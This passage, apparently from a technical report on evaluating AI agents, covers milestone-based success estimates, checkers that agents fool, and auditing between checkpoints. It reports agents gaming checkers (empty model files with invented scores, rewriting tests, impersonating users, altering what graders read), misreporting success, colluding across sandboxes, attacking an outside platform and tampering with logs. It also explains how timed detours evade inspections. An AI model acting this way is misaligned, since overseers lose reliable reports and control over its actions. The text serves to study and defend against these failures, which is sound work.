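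If the agent never passes one of the stages, the product is zero. For such cases, Phuong and colleagues had the model propose several next actions, ranked by its estimate of their probability, and an expert picked the first useful one. Picking the option in position i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even picking the top option halves it. Højmark and colleagues tested this on the simple task of repeatedly doubling a number, which GPT-3.5 completed 96% of the time. The method estimated a success rate of 0.4%, or 1/2⁸, because the top option was picked eight times in a row.

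### Routes that the milestones exclude

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks with two to eight stages each, such as debugging a program or following clues through a set of folders. They ran every stage 100 times, starting from the agent's own successful runs of the previous stage. They then multiplied the stage success rates and compared the result with the success rate of 100 complete runs. They scored the complete runs once on whether the agent got the right answer at every milestone in the right order, and once on the final answer alone.

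| Task | Estimate | Upper limit of the estimate | All milestones, in order | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freon volumes | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 32% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
| Collatz sequence | 67% | 75% | 72% | 76% |
| Marathon pace | 18% | 23% | 20% | 25% |
| Modifying a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
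| Debugging | 36% | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

When the complete runs had to pass every milestone in order, the true rate lay outside the 97.5% confidence interval for only one task, modifying a program twice. When only the final answer counted, the true rate lay above the interval for the first seven tasks in the table. The misses for the Collatz sequence and marathon pace are small enough to be due to chance, since a rate measured on 100 runs is uncertain by about four points. But the estimates for the first three tasks are too low by 18 to 40 points.

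The agents reached correct answers by routes that the milestones ruled out. In the marathon task, for example, one milestone required a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. The method also suited these tasks because each stage depended on the one before. Højmark and colleagues expect larger errors on tasks like debugging a big program, where agents can fix the faults in many orders.

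This is the same mistake as a false fail, and a single badly chosen milestone can cause it. Suppose the database agent copies the records through an export file in 60% of runs and through a live link in the rest, and completes the migration 80% of the time either way. If the first milestone is "an export file exists", the stage rates are 60% and 80%, and the estimate is 48%. Changing the milestone to "an export file exists or a live link is running" raises the estimate to the correct 80%.

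But a low estimate is correct when the skipped milestone is a mandated checkpoint. A company that requires a tested backup (B) and an approval (A) has no reason to count a migration as a success if it skipped either one. Someone testing whether the agent can steal the records, however, has to count every route that works.

The experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than current models. Excluding routes lowers the estimate for any model, but the size of the error may have changed, since a stronger agent can skip more steps and repair more mistakes. Agents in 2026 tests still do better than their stage results suggest. In *Imaging-101* (2026), which tests coding agents on scientific imaging, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 3 of 22 tasks for which it had failed separate tests of both its plan and its code modules.

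*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long sequences of calls to online services. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 94.9% of the steps when it did them separately, which predicts a success rate of 0.949²⁰, or about 35%, on sequences of 20. It completed 72.7% of them. Part of this gap comes from the grading, because the long tasks check only the final answer and the earlier results that later steps depend on, but the rest is probably real ability.

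Agents that repair their own errors can produce a gap of this size. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run at each step as clean, containing an error, or permanently failed. Suppose an agent introduces an error at 5% of steps. At each step after that, it has a 50% chance of repairing the error and a 10% chance of making it permanent. After 20 steps, the run has an 80% chance of being clean, whereas multiplying the 95% chance of avoiding an error at each step over 20 steps gives 36%. Real agents may recover much less often. The paper cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed their mistakes and often never recovered from them.

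### Prepared starts that are too clean

The milestone method can also overestimate success. Suppose the database agent gets the new database running (N) in 95% of runs, but overwrites the only backup in 30% of those. When testers start the agent from a state where N holds and the backup is intact, it completes a test restore (B) 90% of the time. The predicted success rate for both stages is 0.95 × 0.90 = 86%, but the true rate is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 60%.

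Starting from states the agent reached itself would give the right answer, because 30% of those starts would have no backup. The starting state also changed the estimate in the program-modifying task above. Only seven of 100 runs passed its first milestone, all with poor solutions. Starting the second stage from those solutions gave an estimate of 0.1%, while starting from a person's solution gave 4.3%. The measured rate for passing both milestones in order was 1%.

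Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a measure of such gaps, the horizon residual:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

P_expected is the success rate predicted from the separate stages, and P_observed is the success rate of end-to-end runs. In the paper's example, a coding agent has four repairs to make and succeeds at each one 80% of the time from a clean start, so the expected rate is 0.8⁴ = 0.41. If end-to-end runs succeed only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as expected. Having four chances to fail explains the drop from 80% to 41%, so only the further drop to 10% needs a special explanation.

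A residual of zero means the prediction was right, and a negative one means end-to-end runs did better than predicted. GPT-5.5's residual on the 20-step sequences is −0.73.

If every run must follow the same path, the residual is also the sum of ln(qᵢ/rᵢ) over all stages, where qᵢ is the pass rate for stage i from a clean start and rᵢ is its pass rate in end-to-end runs that passed all the earlier stages. If the terms were 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the largest loss would appear at the third repair. The cause may lie earlier, for example in a first repair that passed its test but left the code harder to change.

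Measuring the residual takes many runs. With 100 runs of each stage and 100 of the whole task, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives a 95% range of about 0.8 to 2.0 for the example. With 20 runs of each, the range is about 0 to 2.8, so the gap could be due to chance. Nine tenths of the uncertainty comes from the whole-task runs. The residual is therefore hardest to measure when agents rarely complete the whole task, which is when testers most need the milestone method. For those tasks, testers can only assume that the residual is similar to the one they measured on easier tasks.

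### How much inherited errors matter

SWE-Milestone, by Deng and colleagues, tested agents on milestones that DeepCommit had extracted from software projects. Agents either started each milestone from the project's official code or worked through the milestones in sequence, building on their own earlier changes. Scores were above 80% when agents started from the official code, but the best score when they worked in sequence was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

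Multiplying these scores would not predict how often an agent finishes a project, because they are not pass rates. Each score combines the share of required tests that the agent fixed with the share of changed test results that were improvements, so breaking even a small share of existing tests lowers it sharply. The average milestone has about 17 tests to fix and 6,218 that must keep passing. An agent that fixes all 17 but breaks 20 others scores about 64%, although it has broken only 0.3% of the existing tests. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate while damage to existing functions built up. In continuous work, no agent got every test passing on more than 13.37% of milestones.

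In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 chains of related bugs from real Python projects. Nearly all the chains were three bugs long. The models fixed an average of 58.9% of the bugs when all earlier fixes in the code were correct, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5.

| Position in the chain | Correct earlier fixes | Its own earlier fixes |
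|---|---|---|
| First bug | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second bug | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third bug | 75.9% | 28.2% |

The two columns are almost equal for the first bug, where there are no earlier fixes to inherit. With the standard agent, 318 of the 663 failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same model had fixed when it started from correct code. Some of these would have happened anyway, since a model that fixes a bug half the time will often succeed in one run and fail in another. Where Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to a single file, the earlier fix had usually changed too little rather than too much. In one chain, the original developers' fix covered five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report mentioned. A later test then failed even though the agent had edited the right file correctly. Letting the agent keep its conversation history between bugs barely changed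 the average.

The drop from 58.9% to 36.5% overstates the problem for the milestone method, because it includes bugs that came after a failed fix. The method requires only the rate at which the agent passes a stage after passing the earlier ones. The models fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains with correct earlier code and in 17.0% with their own, a residual of only 0.16. In these chains, most of the drop evidently came from runs that had already failed to fix a bug. Longer chains may behave differently. Jin and colleagues also kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of the bugs from correct code.

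Some test suites use clean starts on purpose. *EvoArena* (2026) replaces the agent's code with the reference version after every step, so that one failure doesn't affect later scores. This is a good way to compare agents on single steps, but it leaves out the damage from earlier failures that agents would have to deal with in a real project.

Stage rates can also fall because a task is long. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated business tasks of increasing size. After failing a check, agents passed it within seven more tries 87.9% of the time on the smallest tasks and 73.0% on the largest. Some results passed one stage but were unusable in the next. In the social-media tasks, agents ran a supplied script successfully and submitted its output, but a later step rejected it for breaking a rule about sources or about how much the audience was already receiving.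 The rejection rate rose from 3.4% on the smallest tasks to 16.5% on the largest. Among runs that met at least 90% of their local goals, the share that completed the whole task fell from 95.3% to 71.6%.

A positive residual does not show which of these problems caused it. Peng and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, such as clearing the conversation history while leaving the files as they are. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) used this approach on the final stage, a statistical comparison that some agents could do in isolation but never passed in end-to-end runs. Inserting correct data at two earlier points showed that poor tracking of the animals was not the only cause of these failures.

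### What a record of failures proves

In tests for dangerous abilities, an agent may fail every run at every milestone. The estimated success rate is then zero, though the true rate may be higher. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what can be inferred from such a record about an agent that gets many attempts.

In this model, the agent must pass k milestones in order and has a budget of B attempts, each a try at one milestone. The risk depends on how much progress a failure erases. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the start, as when a network detects an intruder and locks them out completely. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, as when a stolen password still works after the next step of an attack has failed. Checkpoints that preserve only some of the progress fall between these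 two cases.

| After a failure | What the agent needs | Chance of finishing is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | k successes in a row | (B − k + 1) × p₁p₂…pₖ |
| Full retention | k successes in total | C(B, k) × p₁p₂…pₖ |

Here p₁ to pₖ are the pass rates of the milestones, and C(B, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of B. A run of k successes in a row can start at only B − k + 1 points, so the risk under full reset grows in proportion to the number of attempts. Under full retention, it grows roughly with the k-th power of that number while the risk is small.

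Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the model to a result from Phuong and colleagues' tests, in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". They ask how many attempts such an agent could make before testers could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing was at most 1%.

1. If all four milestones have the same pass rate p, the chance of 40 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This falls below 2.5% when p is above 8.8%, so the record rules out only rates higher than that.
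2. With p at 8.8%, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.
3. Under full reset, the bound in the table stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.
4. Under full retention, the agent finishes as soon as four of its attempts have succeeded. The chance of this is 0.8% with ten attempts and 1.2% with 11, so the limit is ten.

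These limits hold even if the milestones have different pass rates, so the same 40 failures cover 169 to 185 attempts in one case and ten in the other. Ten attempts at a four-stage task is very few for an agent that can keep trying all day.

More testing helps much less under full retention than under full reset. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, testers would need about 1,200 failures under full reset and 16 million under full retention. A tester who doesn't know how much progress the agent would lose after a failure should assume full retention.

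All of these limits depend on the assumption that, at every milestone and after any history, the agent's chance of success in deployment is no higher than it was from the prepared start. The test does not check this assumption, which could easily be false. An agent that reached a milestone by its own work may have notes or files that the prepared start lacks, and it may learn from its failed attempts. A model that deliberately failed the tests would also break the assumption. The model of the task also assumes that there is no other route to the goal, which Højmark and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt.

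Success at different milestones may also have a common cause. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, so the product of their pass rates is 1/4. If one coin toss decides both steps, the agent completes the task half the time when both succeed on heads, but never when one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. The pass rates are correct in both cases. For a real agent, the coin might be the plan it chooses at the start, which could suit every stage or only some of them.

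### When each error dominates

The milestone method is likely to underestimate whole-task success when a task has several routes, when only the final result counts and when the agent can retry or repair its work. When copying the database records, for example, the agent can compare the two databases, find the missing rows and copy them again, so one failed attempt has little effect on the final result.

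The estimate is likely to be too high when later stages depend on details that the earlier checks ignored, or when mistakes are hard to undo, as with the overwritten backup.

Both errors can affect the same test. On two-step sequences in APIFlow-Bench, the predicted and measured success rates agreed to within 0.1 points overall, but only because large errors in different test environments cancelled out. An accurate average is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on a new task.

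Testers can reduce both errors by choosing milestones that every valid route passes through and by starting each stage from a random sample of the agent's own successful states. When the agent rarely passes the early stages, the few available states may be unusually bad, like the seven poor solutions in the program-modifying task, so testers need to prepare a start instead. The best kind of prepared start depends on which error would do more harm. A company deciding whether to trust an agent with its customer database should include starts with realistic faults, because clean ones could make the agent look safer than it is. A government testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack should use clean starts, accept any route that works and assume that the attacker keeps its progress after a failure.

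## Checkpoints passed without the work being done

Training rewards, partial credit and the milestone method all count a checkpoint as reached when the checker accepts it. Checkers make accidental errors, but an agent can also meet a checker's criteria without doing the work. Training makes this more likely because it reinforces whatever passes.

### Where false passes come from

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking by what the agent exploits, from surface features of an answer to the environment itself. For checkpoints, sorting false passes by how they arise is more useful, because each kind needs a different defence.

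In the simplest case, the agent produces the evidence that a checkpoint looks for without reaching the state itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. One agent had to train a statistical model, but submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. The checker accepted the submission because it only confirmed that the file existed. In the database example, an empty backup file would pass the same kind of check.

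Sign-offs are especially easy to imitate. In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), an agent needed to question someone it couldn't find on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to match. The paper doesn't report whether this earned a checkpoint, but a checker looking for a message to someone with that name would have accepted it. The database agent could get its approval (A) in the same way.

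An agent can also alter what the checker reads. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to compute walking, jumping and running motions for a simulated robot. When the checker ran the agent's program, the program changed the robot's description so that the robot weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any motion pass. The database agent could make the copied records match the originals (M) by deleting from the old database every row it had failed to copy. This is worse than an empty backup file because it destroys the data the checkpoint is meant to protect.

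Some checkers accept actions that resemble the required work but don't accomplish it. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents with rewards for each stage of a task, based partly on a language model's judgment. They warn that an agent could satisfy a condition such as "has retried the fix" by running the same test several times. In practice, they saw agents print text and repeat commands that contributed little. If the database specification included "the agent has investigated every mismatch", the agent could satisfy it by looking up each mismatched record and ignoring the results.

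Finally, a run can meet the condition by accident. Zheng and colleagues found checkers that treated a crash or a skipped test as a pass. Agents exploited this in at least 34 of the cases studied, but such a checker can just as easily pass an honest agent's unfinished work. If the program that compares the two databases crashes before reading any rows and reports zero mismatches, M passes and the agent may treat the copy as complete.

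Copied answers are a separate problem because the required state actually holds. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer, but it downloaded the hidden answers from a public website instead. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination". Copying invalidates a test of ability, but it may not matter to a company that only needs the result. Such a company would be happy for the agent to use a correct copy of the database that a colleague had already made.

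### How often agents cheat

Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded runs (69%). Three people reviewed each run. The runs came from a pool of more than 31,000 public runs on three test suites, but the paper describes no random sampling. It required complete records for each run and included cases where someone had deliberately elicited cheating. Two of the suites, SkillsBench and ClawsBench, had 31,482 public runs between them, and only 62 of those runs (0.2%) were among the 314. The 0.2% is a lower bound on how often agents cheated on those two suites, and the 69% can't be used to estimate that rate.

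The 314 also include failed attempts. One agent used an off-limits service to place its answer in a protected folder and still scored zero.

The median first attempt to fake a checkpoint came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came 76% of the way through. The agent had usually done legitimate work before then. An agent that passed the early checkpoints honestly may still fake a later one, so testers should not relax the checks as a run goes on.

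Other studies give rates for more clearly defined sets of runs:

- *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Seven agents cheated in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted solutions that they had recognized as invalid.
- Thaman planted no extra weaknesses and copied the usual design of public test suites. Across 13 models from 2024 and 2025, cheating ranged from 0% to 13.9%.
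- *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

Much of the difference probably comes from how easy cheating was and how hard the honest work was. When Thaman made the honest solutions harder but left the shortcuts unchanged, cheating increased for all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3, and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low cheating rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be honest on hard ones.

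In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym used an unsanctioned message board, although they were running in separate sandboxes. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated in August, and Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

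noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. They had only six days on site, so their account of the motive is a reconstruction. But the incident shows that agents may put great effort into learning how a hidden check works, and that an auditor can't assume a transcript is genuine.

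### Whether more checks help

Checkpoints give an agent more checks to cheat on than a single final test does. There is evidence both that this encourages cheating and that it makes cheating harder.

Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps and found that cheating rose sharply at five. This is weaker evidence against extra checks than it looks. The average rate at five steps was 8.1%, or only about five of the 65 chains of that length, and it levelled off at six and seven steps although each step added another check. Thaman attributes the rise to the fifth step being the first whose result the agent can't verify itself.

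Lean4AgenticRL provides better evidence that a new check can itself become a target. When Wang and colleagues rewarded agents for satisfying the judge at each stage, without penalizing rituals, the agents repeated commands 66.8% more often than the original model did.

Checks that depend on one another are hard to pass without doing the work. In one of Thaman's chains, the agent must find the period when a service malfunctioned, pick out the affected requests and match each one to its data. The grader recomputes the results and checks that the requests fall within the right period, so it rejects an invented list even if the format is perfect. Stricter verification of intermediate steps reduced cheating from 6.5% to 4.4%.

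The effect of adding checkers depends on how their results are combined and whether they share a weakness. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of fooling each of five checkers.

| Rule | What the agent gains by cheating | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credit for each checkpoint | At least one undeserved credit | 67% |
| All five must pass, each on separate evidence | A completely faked run | 0.03% |
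| All five must pass, all read from one log | A completely faked run | 20% |

The 0.03% figure is too optimistic, because an agent rarely has to fake every checkpoint. It can do four honestly and fake the one it finds too hard, which raises the chance back to 20%. The timing of the cheating in Zheng and colleagues' runs suggests that agents often do something like this.

A chain protects a checkpoint only if faking that checkpoint causes a failure later. An agent that fakes N will fail at S, but faking the backup test (B) or the approval (A) causes no later failure. Extra checkpoints therefore protect landmarks much better than they protect mandated checkpoints, which need strong evidence of their own.

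### Defences and their measured effect

Thaman tested four defences separately and together.

| Defence | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Varied file names or codes in each run | 5.2% |
| Verification of intermediate steps | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Strict grader outside the agent's reach | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The agents completed 83.2% of tasks without the defences and 82.8% with all four, so the defences hardly affected honest work. If each defence had independently removed its usual share of the cheating, 1.3% would have remained. The measured figure was 0.8%, which suggests that the defences mostly block different ways of cheating. Newer models may find ways to cheat that these defences don't block.

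#### Hidden and varied checks

Varying a check works best when it changes exactly what the cheat relies on. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models to find the rule that explains which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead, which satisfied a checker that tested only those trains. A second check renamed every train, so these lists failed while real rules still worked.

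The second check exposed no such lists from GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort but 84 at high effort, so more reasoning did not prevent them. Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of another model, one on the simple check and one with renamed trains. The first increasingly passed the simple check without finding a rule, while the second showed almost no gap between the two checks. These results come from a single kind of logic puzzle. For the database, a tester could compare a random sample of records chosen after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't prepare only the records that will be checked.

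#### Checkers the agent cannot write to

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models to write code and gave them write access to the tests that scored it, without prompting them to use it. From the start, the models tried to rewrite the tests, but their code still failed the rewritten versions. After about ten training steps, they mostly went back to solving the problems. After about 25, they began replacing the tests with ones that checked nothing, and this soon became their main strategy. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions, so a short period of honest behaviour in training is poor evidence that write access is safe. On easier problems, however, one of the two models never went back to cheating.

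Zheng and colleagues calculated how many of the cheating routes in their runs each kind of isolation would have closed. Running the checker in a separate environment was the most effective. It would have protected 82% to 95% of the affected tasks against four weaknesses: exposed answers, changes to the checker's files, undeclared submissions and forged scores. Blocking network access would have had an effect of only about 2%. These figures assume that agents would not have looked for other routes.

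No form of isolation helped with checkers that accept a crash as a pass, or with conditions that fail to capture the purpose of the task. Leaving a checkpoint unestablished when its check doesn't finish solves the crash problem. Isolation also has trouble with submissions that contain the cheat, like the program that changed the robot's weight.

#### Repairing checkers in advance

Developers can look for weaknesses in a checker before an agent finds them. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses three language-model agents. One tries to pass the checker without doing the task, another repairs the checker, and a third confirms that a legitimate solution still passes. Repeating this process cut the success rate of attacks from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, which tests writing fast code for graphics chips. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, the rate fell only from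 50% to 39%.

The difference may arise because Terminal Bench tasks vary more, so a repair to one checker helps less with the next. A task can also have several weaknesses, so blocking one way to cheat could leave others open. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks, and the models found a way on 409. A company's migration has its own set of checks, so the Terminal Bench result is probably the better guide to what repairs would achieve there.

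#### Penalties for rituals

Lean4AgenticRL limits what an agent can gain from satisfying the judge. Where stage rewards apply, each step starts with a score of 1 if the whole run succeeds and −1 if it fails. Meeting a stage's goal adds 0.5 in a successful run and 0.2 in a failed one, and missing it subtracts the same amount. A step in a failed run therefore scores at most −0.8, and a step in a successful run scores at least 0.5 unless it is penalized.

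Simple programs then look for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar patterns. A step that matches one of these patterns scores −1 or lower, and other steps get no bonus, so the agent can't earn anything by trying to satisfy this check. After 30 training steps, agents trained with the penalties almost never repeated commands and fixed 56.0% of the bugs on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.4% without the penalties. The penalties cover only listed patterns, so an agent that varied its pointless commands might avoid them.

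#### Evidence of how a state was produced

A checker can check how a state was produced as well as whether it holds. Zheng and colleagues' system uses tools outside the agent's control to record which files the agent changed, what the checker read and where the score came from. It gave a verdict on 126 of 144 test runs and was right on 96% of those. It certified none of the 60 runs with deliberate cheating as clean, but it wrongly flagged three honest runs as cheating. The full analysis cost $5 to $10 per run.

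A language model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right 36% of the time on a separate sample of 40 runs. It missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Because the samples differ, the exact gap is unreliable, but it is too large to ignore. For B, useful evidence would include a log that the agent can't edit, showing which backup file the restore program read and how many rows it produced.

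#### Independent second observations

None of these studies isolates the effect of a second observation, but one would have exposed several false passes. Thaman's grader detected the empty model file by recomputing the results on hidden data. However, a second observation adds little if it relies on the same log or name as the first.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents on Discord, a chat service where people can change their display names but not their account numbers. When someone took the name of an agent's owner, the agent noticed the different account number and refused to obey. But in a new private channel, it relied on the name and tone of the messages and accepted the impostor. A checker for A should therefore look up the approver's permanent account number. For a switch this important, someone should also ask the approver through a channel the agent can't use. For B, a second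 machine that the agent can't reach could restore the backup and count the rows.

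## Auditing what happens between checkpoints

Even if every check is accurate, checkpoints cover only a few moments of a run. An agent can do serious harm between two of them and still pass both. To find out whether it did, an auditor has to follow the run itself or rely on a record that the agent can't change.

### The detour argument

Suppose the database agent speeds up the copying by opening the records to an outside transfer service for ten minutes, then restores the access settings. It still reaches N, B, M, A and S in a permitted order. A detour like this can get past any list of checkpoints:

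1. Take a run that satisfies the specification, with states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ.
2. Pick one of its states, sᵢ, and a forbidden state x. In x, outsiders can read the records (E), but every checkpoint has the same value as in sᵢ.
3. Send the agent from sᵢ to x and back. The run is now s₀, …, sᵢ, x, sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, …, sₙ.
4. The last state is the same as before, so the final condition still holds.
5. All the original states are still in the run, so the agent still reaches every checkpoint.
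6. The order is still correct. Any checkpoint that holds in x already held at the first visit to sᵢ, and everything that had to come before it had already happened.

The new run passes even though it went through x. Requiring the agent to reach these states in this order therefore doesn't rule out entering x, unless the agent can't make the detour or the detour changes something that a checkpoint tests. Adding checkpoints of the same kind doesn't help, because the new run still contains the states that satisfied them.

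Required orders forbid some states. For example, requiring approval before the switch excludes any state in which traffic has moved without approval. But no order applies to E because it is not a checkpoint, and making it one would require the agent to expose the records.

### Safety and liveness

In 1985, the computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider precisely defined safety and liveness properties for runs that never end. If a run breaks a safety property, such as "outsiders never read the records", it does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Any unfinished run can still go on to satisfy a liveness property, such as "a test restore eventually succeeds".

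These definitions shorten the detour argument. Any beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property, even if the run has already passed through E. At least one run that exposed the records therefore satisfies the property, which means the property doesn't imply that the agent never exposes them.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "no switch until there is an approval" (¬S U A) combines the safety property "no switch happens before an approval" with the liveness property "an approval eventually comes". Likewise, in a checkpoint specification, the required orders are safety properties, and the requirement that the agent reach each checkpoint is a liveness property.

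Adding a deadline changes the classification. "The test restore succeeds within 10,000 steps" is a safety property, because a run that breaks it does so at step 10,000. The detour still passes, because this rule doesn't refer to E either.

### Time limits, permanent harm and logs

A tight time limit can make a detour impossible. Suppose an agent on the ten-by-ten grid can move in all four directions but has only 18 moves. The shortest route uses all of them, so the agent can't step into a forbidden cell and back, which would bring the total to 20. It could still take a different shortest route that runs through the forbidden cell. Real tasks have much looser limits. If a migration normally takes three to five hours, a ten-minute exposure will not stand out.

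The argument holds even when the harm is permanent, because the checker examines only the company's databases and settings. If an outsider copies the records during those ten minutes, that can't be undone, but the databases and settings still return to their earlier condition. The harm causes a failure only if a checkpoint tests for it. For example, if the detour deletes records from the copy, M fails at the next comparison, but the check doesn't undo the damage.

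An append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes or deletions, gives better protection. "The log contains no record of outside access" is a condition on a single state, so checking it once at the end covers the whole run if logging never stopped. An agent that switches off logging for an hour could have outside access in that time without it being recorded, so the checkpoint should also require an unbroken series of entries, such as one a minute. The log must also be out of the agent's reach, since agents sometimes tamper with what a checker reads.

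It is even better to prevent the detour. If the agent's account has no permission to change the access settings, the agent can't open the records to outsiders that way, and the auditor only has to check the permissions.

### How often an inspection catches a short exposure

Without a complete log, an auditor can inspect the environment at intervals. Suppose the records are exposed for 5 steps and the auditor inspects the settings every 40 steps, starting at a random point. Of the 40 equally likely starting points, 5 put an inspection inside the exposure, so the auditor has a 12.5% chance of seeing it. In general, the chance is the length of the exposure divided by the interval between inspections, up to 100%.

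| Interval between inspections | Chance of seeing a 5-step exposure |
|---|---|
| 5 steps | 100% |
| 10 steps | 50% |
| 40 steps | 12.5% |
| 200 steps | 2.5% |

Repeated exposures are easier to catch. If the agent exposes the records ten times at unrelated moments, inspecting every 40 steps gives a 74% chance of seeing at least one exposure. But the first exposure may do all the harm.

These figures assume that the agent doesn't adapt to the inspections. If it knows the schedule, it can expose the records just after one inspection and restore the settings before the next, so the chance of seeing the exposure falls to zero. An auditor can prevent this by deciding at random, at each step, whether to inspect. With a 1 in 40 chance of inspection per step, the probability of seeing a 5-step exposure is 11.9%, almost as high as before, and the agent can't predict the inspections.

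Checks that run only when the agent reaches a checkpoint are especially easy to avoid, because the agent's progress determines when they happen. The database agent can restore the access settings before it reports that the copying is finished.

### What the environment's state leaves out

Inspecting the state more often doesn't help detect misconduct that leaves it unchanged. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and sending messages. In this model, only changing data alters the environment, so checking the database can't reveal that an agent read data improperly or sent a false message.

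One example comes from τ-bench, a test suite in which agents handle customer-service requests under a company's written rules. A customer whose flight was delayed falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but passed the case to a human colleague with a note describing the customer as a Gold member. The agent received full marks because it had looked up the account and changed nothing in the database. The colleague might well have granted compensation that the customer was not entitled to.

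A message log would record this statement, but someone would still have to compare it with the account. Improper reading needs a separate log, because the database agent could open a table of staff salaries unrelated to the migration and leave the table unchanged.

Unequal treatment may not show up in any single run. Suppose an agent sometimes asks customers for a second proof of identity, which the rules allow, but asks one group twice as often as another. Each conversation follows the rules on its own, so detecting the difference requires a rule that compares several runs, called a hyperproperty. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) note in *AgentLTL* that the temporal logic they use to write rules for agents cannot express hyperproperties.

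An auditor can instead compare rates across many runs. If the agent asks 20 of 200 customers in one group and 40 of 200 in the other, the difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.5. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still come from differences in what the two groups requested.

### Successful runs with hidden violations

Cao and colleagues measured how often successful runs on τ-bench contain problems that the test doesn't detect. They ran three models four times on each airline and retail task. GPT-5 then judged each run, using the company's rules, the correct solution and the full transcript. A success still counted only if the agent passed six requirements:

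- It followed the company's rules.
- It described those rules correctly.
- It did what it claimed to have done.
- It reported data accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

| Agent and domain | Successes by the original test | Successes that met all six requirements | Share of successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
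| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The extra requirements also changed the ranking. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 had more successes than Kimi-K2-Thinking under the original test but fewer under the stricter one.

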